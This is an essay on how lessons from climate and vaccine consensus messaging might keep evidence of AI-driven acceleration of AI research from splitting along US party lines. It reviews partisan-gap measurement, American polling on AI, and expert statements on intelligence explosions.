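# Keeping evidence of AI acceleration from becoming partisan: lessons from climate and vaccine communication

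## What depolarizing communication means and where opinion on AI stands

Depolarizing communication is the attempt to present factual claims so that people on opposite political sides will judge them alike. Researchers in political science, psychology and public health have studied it mostly in the United States, and mostly on climate change and vaccines, where Democrats and Republicans answer factual questions very differently. They have tried messages about how many experts agree, messengers from the audience's own side, and appeals to the audience's values or identity.

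AI systems do a growing share of the work of AI research, which could make AI progress speed up (AI acceleration). This claim may become partisan, as claims about climate and vaccines did. If AI acceleration happens, governments may have little time to respond, and the early evidence will probably be patchy. It would help if Democrats and Republicans interpreted that evidence in roughly the same way. It is an open question whether the experience with climate and vaccines offers any way to achieve this, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

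### Factional coding

Most factual claims never acquire a political side. In the United States, a person's opinion on climate change is a fairly good guide to how they vote, but their opinion on whether antibiotics work against viruses is not. Factional coding is the process by which accepting or rejecting a claim comes to signal which side a person is on.

Most people have no opinion about a claim when it first appears. It tends to become partisan after politicians or commentators on one side take it up, often together with a remedy their side already liked. Their opponents attack the remedy and, before long, the claim. Supporters who have no time to read the science follow their leaders' positions (a party cue). Once enough of them have done so, stating the belief more or less reveals how a person votes, and new evidence reaches an audience that already knows which answer belongs to which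 party. COVID-19 vaccines went through this process within about a year, while climate change took much longer.

Psychologists disagree about why people behave this way. Some think people protect their standing in a group they care about. Others think people trust different sources and, reasoning sensibly from that trust, end up with different information. People's answers diverge in either case, and most experiments measure the divergence but not its cause.

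### Measuring the gap

The partisan gap is the difference between the average answers of two parties' supporters to the same question:

G = (Democratic mean) − (Republican mean)

On a yes-or-no question, the mean is the percentage who say yes. G is positive when Democrats say yes more often and negative when Republicans do.

Researchers measure a message's effect on Democrats and on Republicans by comparing people in each party who saw it with similar people who did not. The gap between the parties changes by the effect on Democrats minus the effect on Republicans. The depolarizing effect is that change, counted as positive when the gap narrows.

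In an invented example, 75% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans accept a claim, so G is 25. One message adds 5 points in each party, which raises acceptance to 80% and 55% but leaves G at 25. Another message instead adds 4 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, which raises acceptance to 79% and 60% and cuts G to 19, a depolarizing effect of 6 points. A researcher who reported only the average gains, 5 and 7 points, would miss that only the second message narrowed the gap between the parties.

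Depolarizing effects are also harder to detect than average effects. Suppose the researcher tests the 4-and-10 message on 2,000 people, half from each party, and shows it to half of each group. The margin of error on the average effect (7 points) is about 4 points, so the researcher can be confident that the message persuades. The margin on the depolarizing effect (6 points) is about 8 points, so the researcher cannot distinguish it from zero. A trial would need more than 7,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it. When a paper reports "no difference between the parties," the study may have been too small to find one.

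Studies put their questions on different scales, so reviewers convert results into a standardized effect size, d or g. This is the difference in average answers between people who saw the message and people who did not, measured in standard deviations. (g is d with a correction for small samples; with hundreds of people the two are practically the same.) If people's leanings follow a bell curve and everyone past a certain point says yes, shifting the curve by 0.1 moves a 50% share to about 54%, a shift of 0.2 moves it to 58%, and a shift of 0.5 moves it to 69%. The same shift has less effect further from the middle, where 0.1 moves 75% to 78% and 90% to just under 92%.

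Because of that last fact, a message with an effect of exactly 0.2 in both parties would raise 75% and 50% to about 81% and 58%. The gap would fall from 25 percentage points to 23, even though the message worked no better on Republicans. A reduction of a point or two in a percentage gap may therefore be only a result of the arithmetic.

### Persuading, narrowing the gap, and following the evidence

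People who want to "communicate the science better" often do not say which of three goals they have. They may want to persuade, which means raising average acceptance. They may want to narrow the partisan gap. Or they may want beliefs to follow the evidence, rising when it gets stronger and falling when it gets weaker.

On climate change these aims are easy to confuse, because the evidence that humans are warming the planet is overwhelming. A message that persuades people also makes their beliefs more accurate, and since Republicans start out less convinced, persuading them narrows the partisan gap too. Where the evidence is unsettled, a message can achieve one aim and fail at another. Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that AI is speeding up its own development. Democrats average 75, Republicans average 50, and a fair reading of the evidence supports about 50. A message that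 raises Republicans to 75 persuades people and closes the gap, but leaves everyone overconfident. A message that lowers Democrats to 50 also closes the gap and makes the public more accurate, but it moves Democrats away from the view an advocate wants them to hold.

Two parties can agree and both be wrong. A gap of zero shows only that party no longer predicts the answer.

### Early evidence of AI acceleration

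The early signs of AI acceleration are indirect. A company announces that AI wrote most of its code. AI agents plan and run experiments that used to take a researcher a week. Scores on tests of research skill rise faster than they did the year before; METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published measurements of this kind in November 2026. Each sign is consistent with acceleration but also has more ordinary explanations. AI can produce more code without speeding up research if the slow part is waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips. Scores can rise because a company bought more chips or hired more people. A model may also do well on tasks with checkable answers but struggle with messier work. The companies with the best records also sell AI, which gives readers of either party a reason for suspicion. Experts disagree about what the evidence shows, and readers can find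 support in it for acceleration or for hype, depending on which they want to find.

### Where American opinion stands

More Americans viewed AI negatively than positively in all five surveys that Roser (2026) compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. The shares varied with the wording, since many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the "more concerned" share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, with nearly all of the rise between 2022 and 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in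 a year, returning to about its 2023 level.

Opinion of AI can sour in both parties at once, so a general decline doesn't show whether the gap between them has changed. Democrats and Republicans have held similar views on AI's overall risk to society. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. Asked how risky AI will be for society, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two of five answers. The gap on benefits to society was about as small, with Republicans slightly higher. The parties differed more on federal funding for AI research, which 54.3% of Democrats and 44.6% of Republicans supported. Support for industry funding differed by only 4 points. The survey introduced AI with examples like self-driving cars and film recommendations, so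 respondents were probably not thinking of machines that do AI research.

Close agreement between the parties on AI may not last. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, split Pew's repeated question by party and found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in June 2025. Republicans had been the more concerned party by about 15 points in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew (2025). Democratic concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while Republican concern fell by 9 points after 2023, so the parties may have matched in 2025 only because their trends were crossing. McClain and Park reported the June 2026 answers by age and not by party, so their figures don't show whether the parties have stayed close.

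Democrats and Republicans did switch places on trust in the US government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that between 2024 and February 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so the obvious explanation is that people were answering about the regulator more than about AI. An earlier Pew survey, from March 2025, supports this explanation. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. When Pew asked the same question about the European Union, the gap reversed, with 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats expressing trust.

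The partisan gap looks wide on the speed of AI development, a question closer to the subject of acceleration. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, the polling center that the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC. It found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. This doesn't show that the gap grew from the 2 points in the Wisconsin figure to 22 in a year, because one question asked how risky AI is and the other asked whether it is developing too fast. A person can think AI is very risky and still want the country to hurry.

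Measuring a trend in opinion requires asking the same question at least twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a largely unchanged panel several questions in early 2026 and again that summer, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results by party. The polling company YouGov appears to have used the same wording to ask about the pace of AI in two polls, one from the turn of June (YouGov, 2026) and one from late July (YouGov, 2026). The table shows these results alongside those from Pew's repeated questions.

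| Question | Source | Earlier: Dem., Rep. | G | Later: Dem., Rep. | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Anderson and Bishop | 2023: 46%, 59% | −13 | June 2025: 51%, 50% | +1 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center | 2024: 54%, 70% | −16 | Feb. 2026: 74%, 61% | +13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center | 2024: 59%, 60% | −1 | Feb. 2026: 65%, 53% | +12 |
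| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb.–Mar. 2026: 77%, 53% | +24 | June–July 2026: 80%, 58% | +22 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb.–Mar. 2026: 45%, 38% | +7 | June–July 2026: 41%, 36% | +5 |
| Oppose new data centers nearby | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Feb.–Mar. 2026: 57%, 39% | +18 | June–July 2026: 69%, 54% | +15 |
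| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov; YouGov | May–June 2026: 71%, 66% | +5 | July 2026: 68%, 56% | +12 |

All three Pew gaps moved toward Democrats being the warier party. Annenberg's hardly moved at all, and the data-center question is a real case of the parallel shift in the invented example: opposition rose by about 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in four months, and the parties ended up almost as far apart as they began. YouGov's gap grew from 5 points to 12, which would be worrying if it were solid. But the July poll had only about 500 supporters of each party, which puts a margin of roughly 8 points on each gap and about 11 on the change between them. (The pollsters also count differently. Pew and Annenberg place independents who lean toward a party with that party, while YouGov lists independents separately, so its partisans are likely to be the more committed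 ones.)

The parties often differ about the remedy, or about what they would give up for it. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats said that keeping AI under human control and protecting workers should be high priorities for the government. According to the Associated Press's account of the poll, carried by Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. In a Politico poll summarized in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump voters in particular put weight on keeping the lead.

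The cleanest comparison comes from an advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, so it should be read with some caution. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters that compared two policies with no regulation. Mandatory guardrails on advanced AI were preferred by 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, while a temporary ban on building more powerful systems was preferred by 73% of Democrats but only 56% of Republicans. The stricter policy widened the partisan gap among the same respondents from 5 points to 17. The group also found that 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. This result deserves less weight because people tend to agree with a statement when they aren't shown the opposing view, and this statement combined a factual claim with a policy.

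One result does not fit the idea that the parties agree about the risks of AI and disagree only about the remedies. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a mid-September poll, a 24-point gap on a question about risk, not remedies. Perceptions of risk may have begun to split by then, or "very serious" may separate people who would have given similar answers on a five-point scale. Nobody can say which until someone repeats the Wisconsin question or a pollster publishes newer results for Pew's question by party.

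If the split is real, party cues could be part of the reason. Fortune notes that by the autumn of 2026 President Trump had come out against slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain. Still, neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a test from the spring in which respondents said whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on each of eight issues. AI regulation divided the parties least, and the center suggests that the issue may be too new for party lines to have formed. But the gap was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. When a question names two politicians, most people answer about the politicians.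 They would presumably react the same way to an announcement about AI acceleration with a politician's name attached.

None of these polls included a question on whether AI is speeding up AI research, so there is no baseline for the partisan gap on that claim. The closest question, in a YouGov poll from around the start of June, was about how well AI thinks and reasons. Overall, 43% of Americans rated it worse than humans, and 38% rated it about the same or better. Republicans split almost evenly, 43% to 42%, while Democrats and independents were more inclined to rate it worse. Democrats, who were more worried about the pace of AI, were if anything less impressed by its abilities. They might accept evidence of acceleration because it confirms that AI is moving too fast, or doubt it because they don't think AI is that capable.

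## How messages about scientific agreement work on climate and vaccines

Most people will never read the research on a disputed question, but they can learn what the researchers concluded. A consensus message gives the percentage of researchers who agree. The best-known example is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. People can understand this without weighing the evidence, and it proposes no policy that either party might dislike. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) pooled US experiments on climate attitudes and had 20 separate samples for consensus messages, more than for any other type of message.

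### The gateway belief model

The theory behind these messages starts from the finding that people commonly underestimate how much scientists agree. Someone who believes the experts are split has a fairly good reason to stay undecided. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 1,104 Americans estimated the percentage of climate scientists who had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. The average estimate was 67%. A 2014 national survey found that only 12% of Americans put the figure at 90% or more.

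The gateway belief model describes what happens when a message corrects the mistake. The person first raises their estimate of how many scientists agree. They then become more convinced that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, which makes them more worried. The beliefs and the worry together make them more supportive of action. The estimate of agreement is called the "gateway" because the message is supposed to affect everything else only by changing that estimate.

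Supporters of the model give two reasons why this should work even on people whose party doubts the claim. First, expert agreement is an easy and usually reliable sign that something is true, so people use it as a shortcut. Second, a conservative can accept fairly easily that climate scientists agree with each other, since that is a belief about scientists and doesn't commit anyone to a view of the climate. The Republican strategist Frank Luntz relied on the same shortcut in 2002, when he advised opponents of climate policy to keep scientific uncertainty at the center of the debate because he expected the public's views to change once people thought the science was settled.

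The 2015 experiment tested ten versions of the 97% message, including plain text, pie charts and metaphors, against a control group that read unrelated articles. People answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100. Those who saw a message raised their estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 points more than the control group did.

The paper's coefficients imply that a 12.8-point rise in perceived agreement has much smaller effects on beliefs, worry and support for action. For each extra point of perceived agreement, belief that climate change is happening rose by 0.12 points and belief in human causes by 0.15, which gives total increases of about 1.5 and 1.9 points. Worry rose by 0.07 points for each point of perceived agreement, plus a little for each point of the two beliefs, or about 1.3 points in total. Support for action rose by 0.08 points for each point of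 either belief and 0.19 for each point of worry, or about half a point out of 100 in total.

### Size of the effects on climate opinion

The same team repeated the experiment on 6,301 Americans, this time with equal groups and one plain-text message. In *The gateway belief model*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) found that every measure moved in the predicted direction, including support for action. Their published effect sizes look larger than they are because they divided each effect by the spread of people's *changes* between the two surveys. The usual definition of d divides by the spread of people's answers, which gives smaller figures because answers vary more from person to person than one person's answers vary over half an hour. The table shows both sets of figures, next to the results of *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*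 (2024).

| Outcome | US replication, as published | US replication, usual definition of d | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans are the cause | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

When the same definition is used, the two studies' results closely match on everything except perceived agreement. The 27-country test had 10,527 participants, recruited largely through social media, and two thirds had a university degree. Participants' average estimate of scientific agreement was already 85% before they saw any message, so they had less to correct. The researchers found no direct effect on support for action. A longer message, which added that 88% of experts call climate change a crisis, worked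 no better.

These figures are close to the average in the wider literature. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022), a meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, found an effect of 0.55 on perceived agreement and 0.12 on belief in the facts. Results were very similar for climate change and genetically modified food, but there were too few vaccine experiments to draw a conclusion. An effect of 0.12 would raise the share of people who believe the facts from 50% to about 55%. That is respectable for a one-sentence message that costs almost nothing to deliver, but it would not transform public opinion.

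Findings differ somewhat on whether any of the effect reaches support for action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and concluded that consensus messages do raise that support. The 2019 replication is presumably one of the nine, in which case it supplies almost half of the participants. The 27-country result doesn't really contradict the 2025 conclusion, since an effect of 0.02 to 0.05 is hard to tell from zero even with thousands of people. An effect that size would raise support from 50% to 51% or 52%.

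Almost all of this evidence comes from online surveys, where people are paid to read what is on the screen. One recent exception is *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), in which research assistants read a short script to US residents on their doorsteps. It is encouraging that beliefs shifted in an ordinary conversation, but the experiment had only 158 participants. Comparing two halves of a group that small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 or more, roughly four times the usual effect on belief, so the experiment can't show whether conversations work better than surveys.

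Stating the percentage of scientists who agree seems to matter. Landrum and Slater, in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research*, describe an experiment in which people who read the phrase "an overwhelming majority of climate scientists" estimated agreement at around 60%, no higher than a control group did. In another study, Landrum and colleagues asked people how many scientists must agree for there to be a consensus, and the average answer was 62%. A reader who sees "scientists agree" may well picture more than a third of them dissenting. However, stating that 97% agree draws attention to the 3% who don't. It also makes the first step of the chain partly a test of memory, because people who have just read "97%" can repeat it when asked for a percentage.

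### Kahan's objection and the reply

The legal scholar Dan Kahan, who studies how cultural identity shapes beliefs about risk, reanalyzed the 2015 data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* and argued that they did not show a chain at all. He pointed out that nearly a third of the people who saw a message answered exactly 97 afterward, but his main objection was to the later steps. The original paper reported how much beliefs, worry and support rose between the two surveys, but it pooled the people who saw a message with the people who read unrelated articles. When Kahan separated the groups, support for action had risen only 2.1 points more with the message than without it, and belief that climate change is happening only 2.5 points more. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The differences for belief in human causes (3.9 points) and worry (2.8 points) were statistically significant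 but small. The result on human causes is also hard to interpret, because the question told people to assume that climate change is happening.

Kahan also argued that the statistical model could not have shown the theory to be wrong. The model's only path from the message led to perceived agreement. The remaining paths only measured whether people who raised one answer also tended to raise another. Suppose some people give higher answers to every question the second time they take a survey, whatever they read in between. Their perceived agreement and their worry would rise together, and the model would show a path from one to the other even if the message had no effect on worry. Kahan ran a simulation to show that the model gives much the same output whether the theory is true or false.

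In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that a message can have a real indirect effect even when its overall effect on the last outcome is too small to detect, and that modern textbooks no longer require researchers to find the overall effect first. The original study had 989 people in the message groups and only 115 in the control group, which made small differences hard to detect. They had also tried a model with paths from the message to every outcome, and the effects along those extra paths disappeared once they accounted for perceived agreement. Most importantly, the larger replication found clear differences between the groups on every outcome. Kahan replied that a big enough sample makes any trivial difference statistically significant.

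The replication shows that a consensus message does change people's own beliefs slightly, which answers Kahan on this point. Landrum and Slater observe that many single experiments miss the effect, which is unsurprising because an experiment needs about 3,100 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1.

Kahan's point about the chain still holds. Random assignment shows how the message affects each answer, but not whether the change in one answer caused the change in another. For example, if the message also makes people think better of climate scientists, perceived agreement and belief could rise together without either causing the other, and the extra paths could still vanish when the model accounts for perceived agreement. The 2019 replication and the 2025 meta-analysis share this limitation. Their good statistical fit shows that the data are compatible with the chain, but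 testing it properly would require changing perceived agreement and nothing else, which is very hard to do. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) provides some evidence for the chain, describing a study in which misinformation lowered perceived agreement and belief fell with it.

### Three vaccine experiments with different results

The earliest US vaccine experiment appears more successful than any on climate. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015) reports an experiment with 206 adults recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Some saw a pie chart stating that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe. Others saw a chart stating that 90% agree that all parents should be required to vaccinate their children, or a chart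 with both claims. People who saw a chart gave higher estimates of agreement than the control group (90% against 84%), were less inclined to believe that vaccines cause autism (d = 0.55), and supported vaccines more (d = 0.44).

The control group had only 43 people, so each effect has a margin of error of about 0.34, and the true effect on support could be anywhere from 0.1 to nearly 0.8. The results also differ from those of the climate experiments, where belief moved about a fifth as much as perceived agreement. Here, a correction of six percentage points came with almost equally large changes in everything else. This difference is more likely due to chance in a small sample than to a special property of vaccines.

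In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, Czarnek and Kossowska (2024) first surveyed 699 people in Poland about COVID-19 vaccines. Those who thought more medical scientists considered the vaccines safe were much less worried about them (a correlation of −0.70) and more convinced that they work (0.69). To test whether perceived agreement causes these attitudes, the researchers then ran two experiments with about 1,660 people in total. Consensus messages raised perceived agreement, and in the experiment with a follow-up the increase lasted at least a week. But attitudes and intentions to get vaccinated did not change detectably, even when the message acknowledged that the public was divided, which the researchers had hoped would irritate skeptics less.

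This is a reason not to infer causation from strong correlations. It is weaker evidence that consensus messages fail on vaccines, because each experiment probably had at most a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12.

The best result for consensus messages on any subject comes from the Czech Republic. In February 2021, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed doctors through the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country must join (*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2022). Of the 9,650 who answered, 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. But in a representative sample of 2,101 adults, the most common guess was that half of doctors trusted the vaccines, and the average guess was 61%.

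In March the researchers showed a random half of that sample three charts of the doctors' answers, then asked everyone about their own vaccination status in eleven more surveys through November. Two weeks after seeing the charts, people's estimates of doctors' trust in the vaccines were 5 points higher than in the control group. From July, when any adult could get a vaccine, the share with at least one dose was about 4 percentage points higher among people who had seen the charts, and the difference held steady into November. Between 70% and 75% of the control group were vaccinated by then, so the charts cut the number of unvaccinated people by roughly a seventh. To check that people weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, Bartoš and colleagues had a different survey company ask the same people about their vaccination status, and asked participants for details from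 their official vaccination certificates. Both checks supported the result.

A four-point change from that starting level corresponds to an effect size of about 0.12, the same as the average effect on belief in the 2022 meta-analysis. The Czech charts were therefore no more powerful than the usual consensus message. Unusually, though, the effect appeared in what people did and lasted for months, whereas in the climate experiments the effect on support for action was close to zero.

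Bartoš and colleagues suggest the effect may depend on how far people misjudge doctors' views and how much they trust doctors, and they expect the method to work better where both are greater. The effect seemed to come from people who had underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccine and had not planned to get vaccinated, although the researchers call that analysis tentative. It may also have helped that the charts showed what doctors were choosing for themselves, which is harder to dismiss than an opinion, and that the numbers came from the doctors' own professional body.

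Timing probably helped as well. In March 2021 only 9% of the Czech sample had been vaccinated, and most people had yet to face the decision. When the Polish experiments began that December, vaccines had been freely available for months and about half the population was still unvaccinated. Many of those people had presumably made up their minds. The size of the mistake can't explain the difference between the two countries, since Poles in the first survey guessed 68%, not far above the Czech figure. A person can also get vaccinated alone in an afternoon, while support for climate action depends on views about taxes, energy and government that a message about scientists doesn't address.

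### Resistance to the message

The message "97% of scientists agree" can sound like an order to agree with them. When people feel pressured, they may respond with anger and counterarguments, which psychologists call reactance. If conservatives react this way, a consensus message could increase the division it was meant to reduce.

Rode and colleagues recount a dispute over whether consensus messages provoke reactance. In 2019 Ma, Dixon and Hmielowski reported that a consensus message provoked it in climate skeptics, especially Republicans and independents, and that skeptics who felt reactance were less supportive of climate policy. Van der Linden's team replied that they found no reactance, although conservatives in their data saw the message as more manipulative than liberals did. Chinn and Hart tested both teams' designs in 2021 and found that people who saw a consensus message felt more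 reactance than people who saw no message. Republicans accounted for the difference. Van der Linden and colleagues answered that the difference between the parties was small.

The evidence so far concerns how the message makes people feel. Pooled results from 20 experiments, with 19,200 participants, better show whether it leaves conservatives less convinced than if they had seen nothing. Rode and colleagues found that consensus messages had an average effect on climate attitudes of 0.09, with 0.11 for liberals and 0.06 for conservatives. The range for conservatives runs from almost exactly zero to 0.13. Other kinds of climate message had an effect of 0.08 on both groups. Consensus messages may therefore work a little less well on conservatives, perhaps because they annoy some of them, but on average they do not backfire.

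A consensus message that works on average can still move some people the other way. Kahan cited one study in which the message backfired among Americans with strong free-market views and another in which it backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the researchers who reported the free-market result did not find it again when they repeated the work with a larger US sample. In Poland, Czarnek and Kossowska found signs that consensus messages increase reactance, the urge to resist perceived pressure, but no sign that this made the messages less effective.

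### What people conclude about the scientists

Near-unanimity among scientists can mean that competent people looked hard and found the same answer, or that everyone in the field shares a bias or is afraid to disagree, so a skeptic can find 97% agreement unconvincing without being angry. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues tested whether people reason this way in *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), using a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans. They asked each person to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, participants rated how likely the claim was to be true and how skilled and how biased the scientists on each side were.

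Among the 847 people who received no other information, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement, or about 12 points between 50% and 99%. Over the same range, people's rating of the agreeing scientists' skill rose by about 7 points, and their rating of those scientists' bias rose by about 5. On average, then, people took high agreement as a sign of both skill and groupthink. Those who took it mainly as a sign of skill changed their belief the most.

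Some participants (26%) became less convinced, on average, as agreement went up. Between 97% and 99% agreement, more than half did, but that figure probably consists largely of noise, because when the true change is close to zero, random variation in people's answers will produce a decline about half the time. The 26% is harder to attribute to noise because it covers the whole range of agreement levels.

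These results also bear on Kahan's argument. Orchinik and colleagues estimated that about 45% of the effect of agreement on belief came through people's judgments about the scientists. If so, messages about agreement change these judgments as well as people's estimates of agreement, which the original gateway model does not allow for. The share was 40% in a second sample and 9% in a third, so it would be unwise to rely on any one of these numbers.

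If people are judging the scientists, telling them more about the science and its institutions may help. Some participants also read a paragraph on the long history and foundations of climate science, which raised belief by a further 2.4 points at any given level of agreement. A paragraph on the safeguards against bias in scientific institutions seemed to raise the scientists' perceived skill by about 2 points, but its effect on belief was uncertain. Neither paragraph did much to change how biased people thought the scientists were, so suspicion of bias may be harder to address, at least in a message of this length.

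### The partisan gap

Consensus messages narrow the gap between the parties on one question, how many scientists agree. The gap narrows most in the 2015 data. The table uses Kahan's reanalysis to compare the message's effects on Democrats and Republicans.

| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Effect on Democrats | Effect on Republicans | Depolarizing effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | +6.2 | +27.7 | +21.5 | ±12 |
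| Belief that climate change is happening | +4.1 | +2.5 | −1.6 | ±10 |
| Belief that humans are the cause | +6.4 | +3.2 | −3.2 | ±9 |
| Worry | +5.4 | +0.9 | −4.5 | ±7 |
| Support for action | +2.2 | +3.5 | +1.3 | ±8 |

Republicans corrected their estimate of agreement far more than Democrats did, but their own views showed no similar pattern. The margins of error are too wide to say whether the gap between the parties on those views narrowed, widened or stayed the same. In the much larger 2019 replication, conservatives and Republicans again changed their estimate of agreement more than liberals and Democrats did, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in how much their own beliefs, worry or support changed.

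Correcting Republicans' estimates of scientific agreement more than Democrats' does little to narrow the gap in belief, because a change in perceived agreement produces a much smaller change in belief. If each point of perceived agreement adds only 0.12 points to belief, then raising Republicans' estimates by 20 points more than Democrats' would narrow the gap by less than 3 points. In the 2019 data, conservatives corrected their estimates more, but the extra correction shifted their own views by only around a hundredth of a standard deviation.

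Some researchers are more optimistic. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments*, a 2022 commentary, notes that information about scientific consensus has reduced partisan polarization in several cases. Van der Linden and colleagues cite two experiments, one with an Australian sample, in which it weakened the link between free-market views and climate belief. These results are worth taking seriously, but they come from individual experiments, and the pooled US evidence doesn't show the same effect. If the estimates of Rode and colleagues are right, a consensus message moves liberals and conservatives slightly and by about the same amount. It would raise acceptance from 75% to about 78% among liberals and from 50% to about 52% among conservatives, widening the gap by about a point. Because the difference between the groups is uncertain,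 the true change could be anything from a narrowing of about 2 points to a widening of about 3.

The vaccine experiments provide little evidence on whether the messages' effect differs by ideology. Van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach found no difference, but with only 43 people in the control group, they were unlikely to detect one. Czarnek and Kossowska also found none, but they ran their study in a country where ideology was only weakly related to vaccine attitudes, so there was little ideological gap for a message to reduce.

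In the 27-country test, right-leaning people raised their estimates of scientific agreement somewhat more than left-leaning people did, which the researchers attributed to their lower starting estimates. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning person both began at 75%, the left-leaning person was likely to raise their estimate more. On a new issue, where neither side has heard much about what experts think, both might start from the same estimate, and a consensus message could then open a gap even in their estimates of how many experts agree.

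## What experts agree on about AI acceleration

The message "97% of climate scientists agree" combines a claim, a group of experts and the share of them who accept it. Nobody can yet supply that share for AI acceleration. Experts do agree on some related claims, such as that AI companies use AI in their research, and a communicator in a hurry may present that agreement as if it covered acceleration itself.

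### Claims that most experts accept

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, held a workshop on AI that does AI research, with participants from leading AI companies, universities, government and nonprofit groups. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies were already using their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them, and that each new generation of models took over tasks that had needed people. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

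The participants also broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion" is possible, in which AI improves AI, each improved AI does the next round of work faster, and the gains compound until people play little part in the research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found similar views in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and later does research on its own.

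A researcher who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 1% and another who puts it at 90% can both sign a statement that an explosion is possible. A consensus message based on that statement would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that experts expect an explosion, and an opponent could fairly call the message misleading.

The closest thing to agreed official wording comes from a 40-member scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members write that the improvement of AI capabilities "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". Elsewhere they write that progress is accelerating "in some areas" and that measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities", which lets a journalist choose the strength of wording that suits the story.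 The members describe the text as a broad consensus that doesn't bind any of them to every point, so it would be wrong to announce that 40 scientists agree AI is accelerating.

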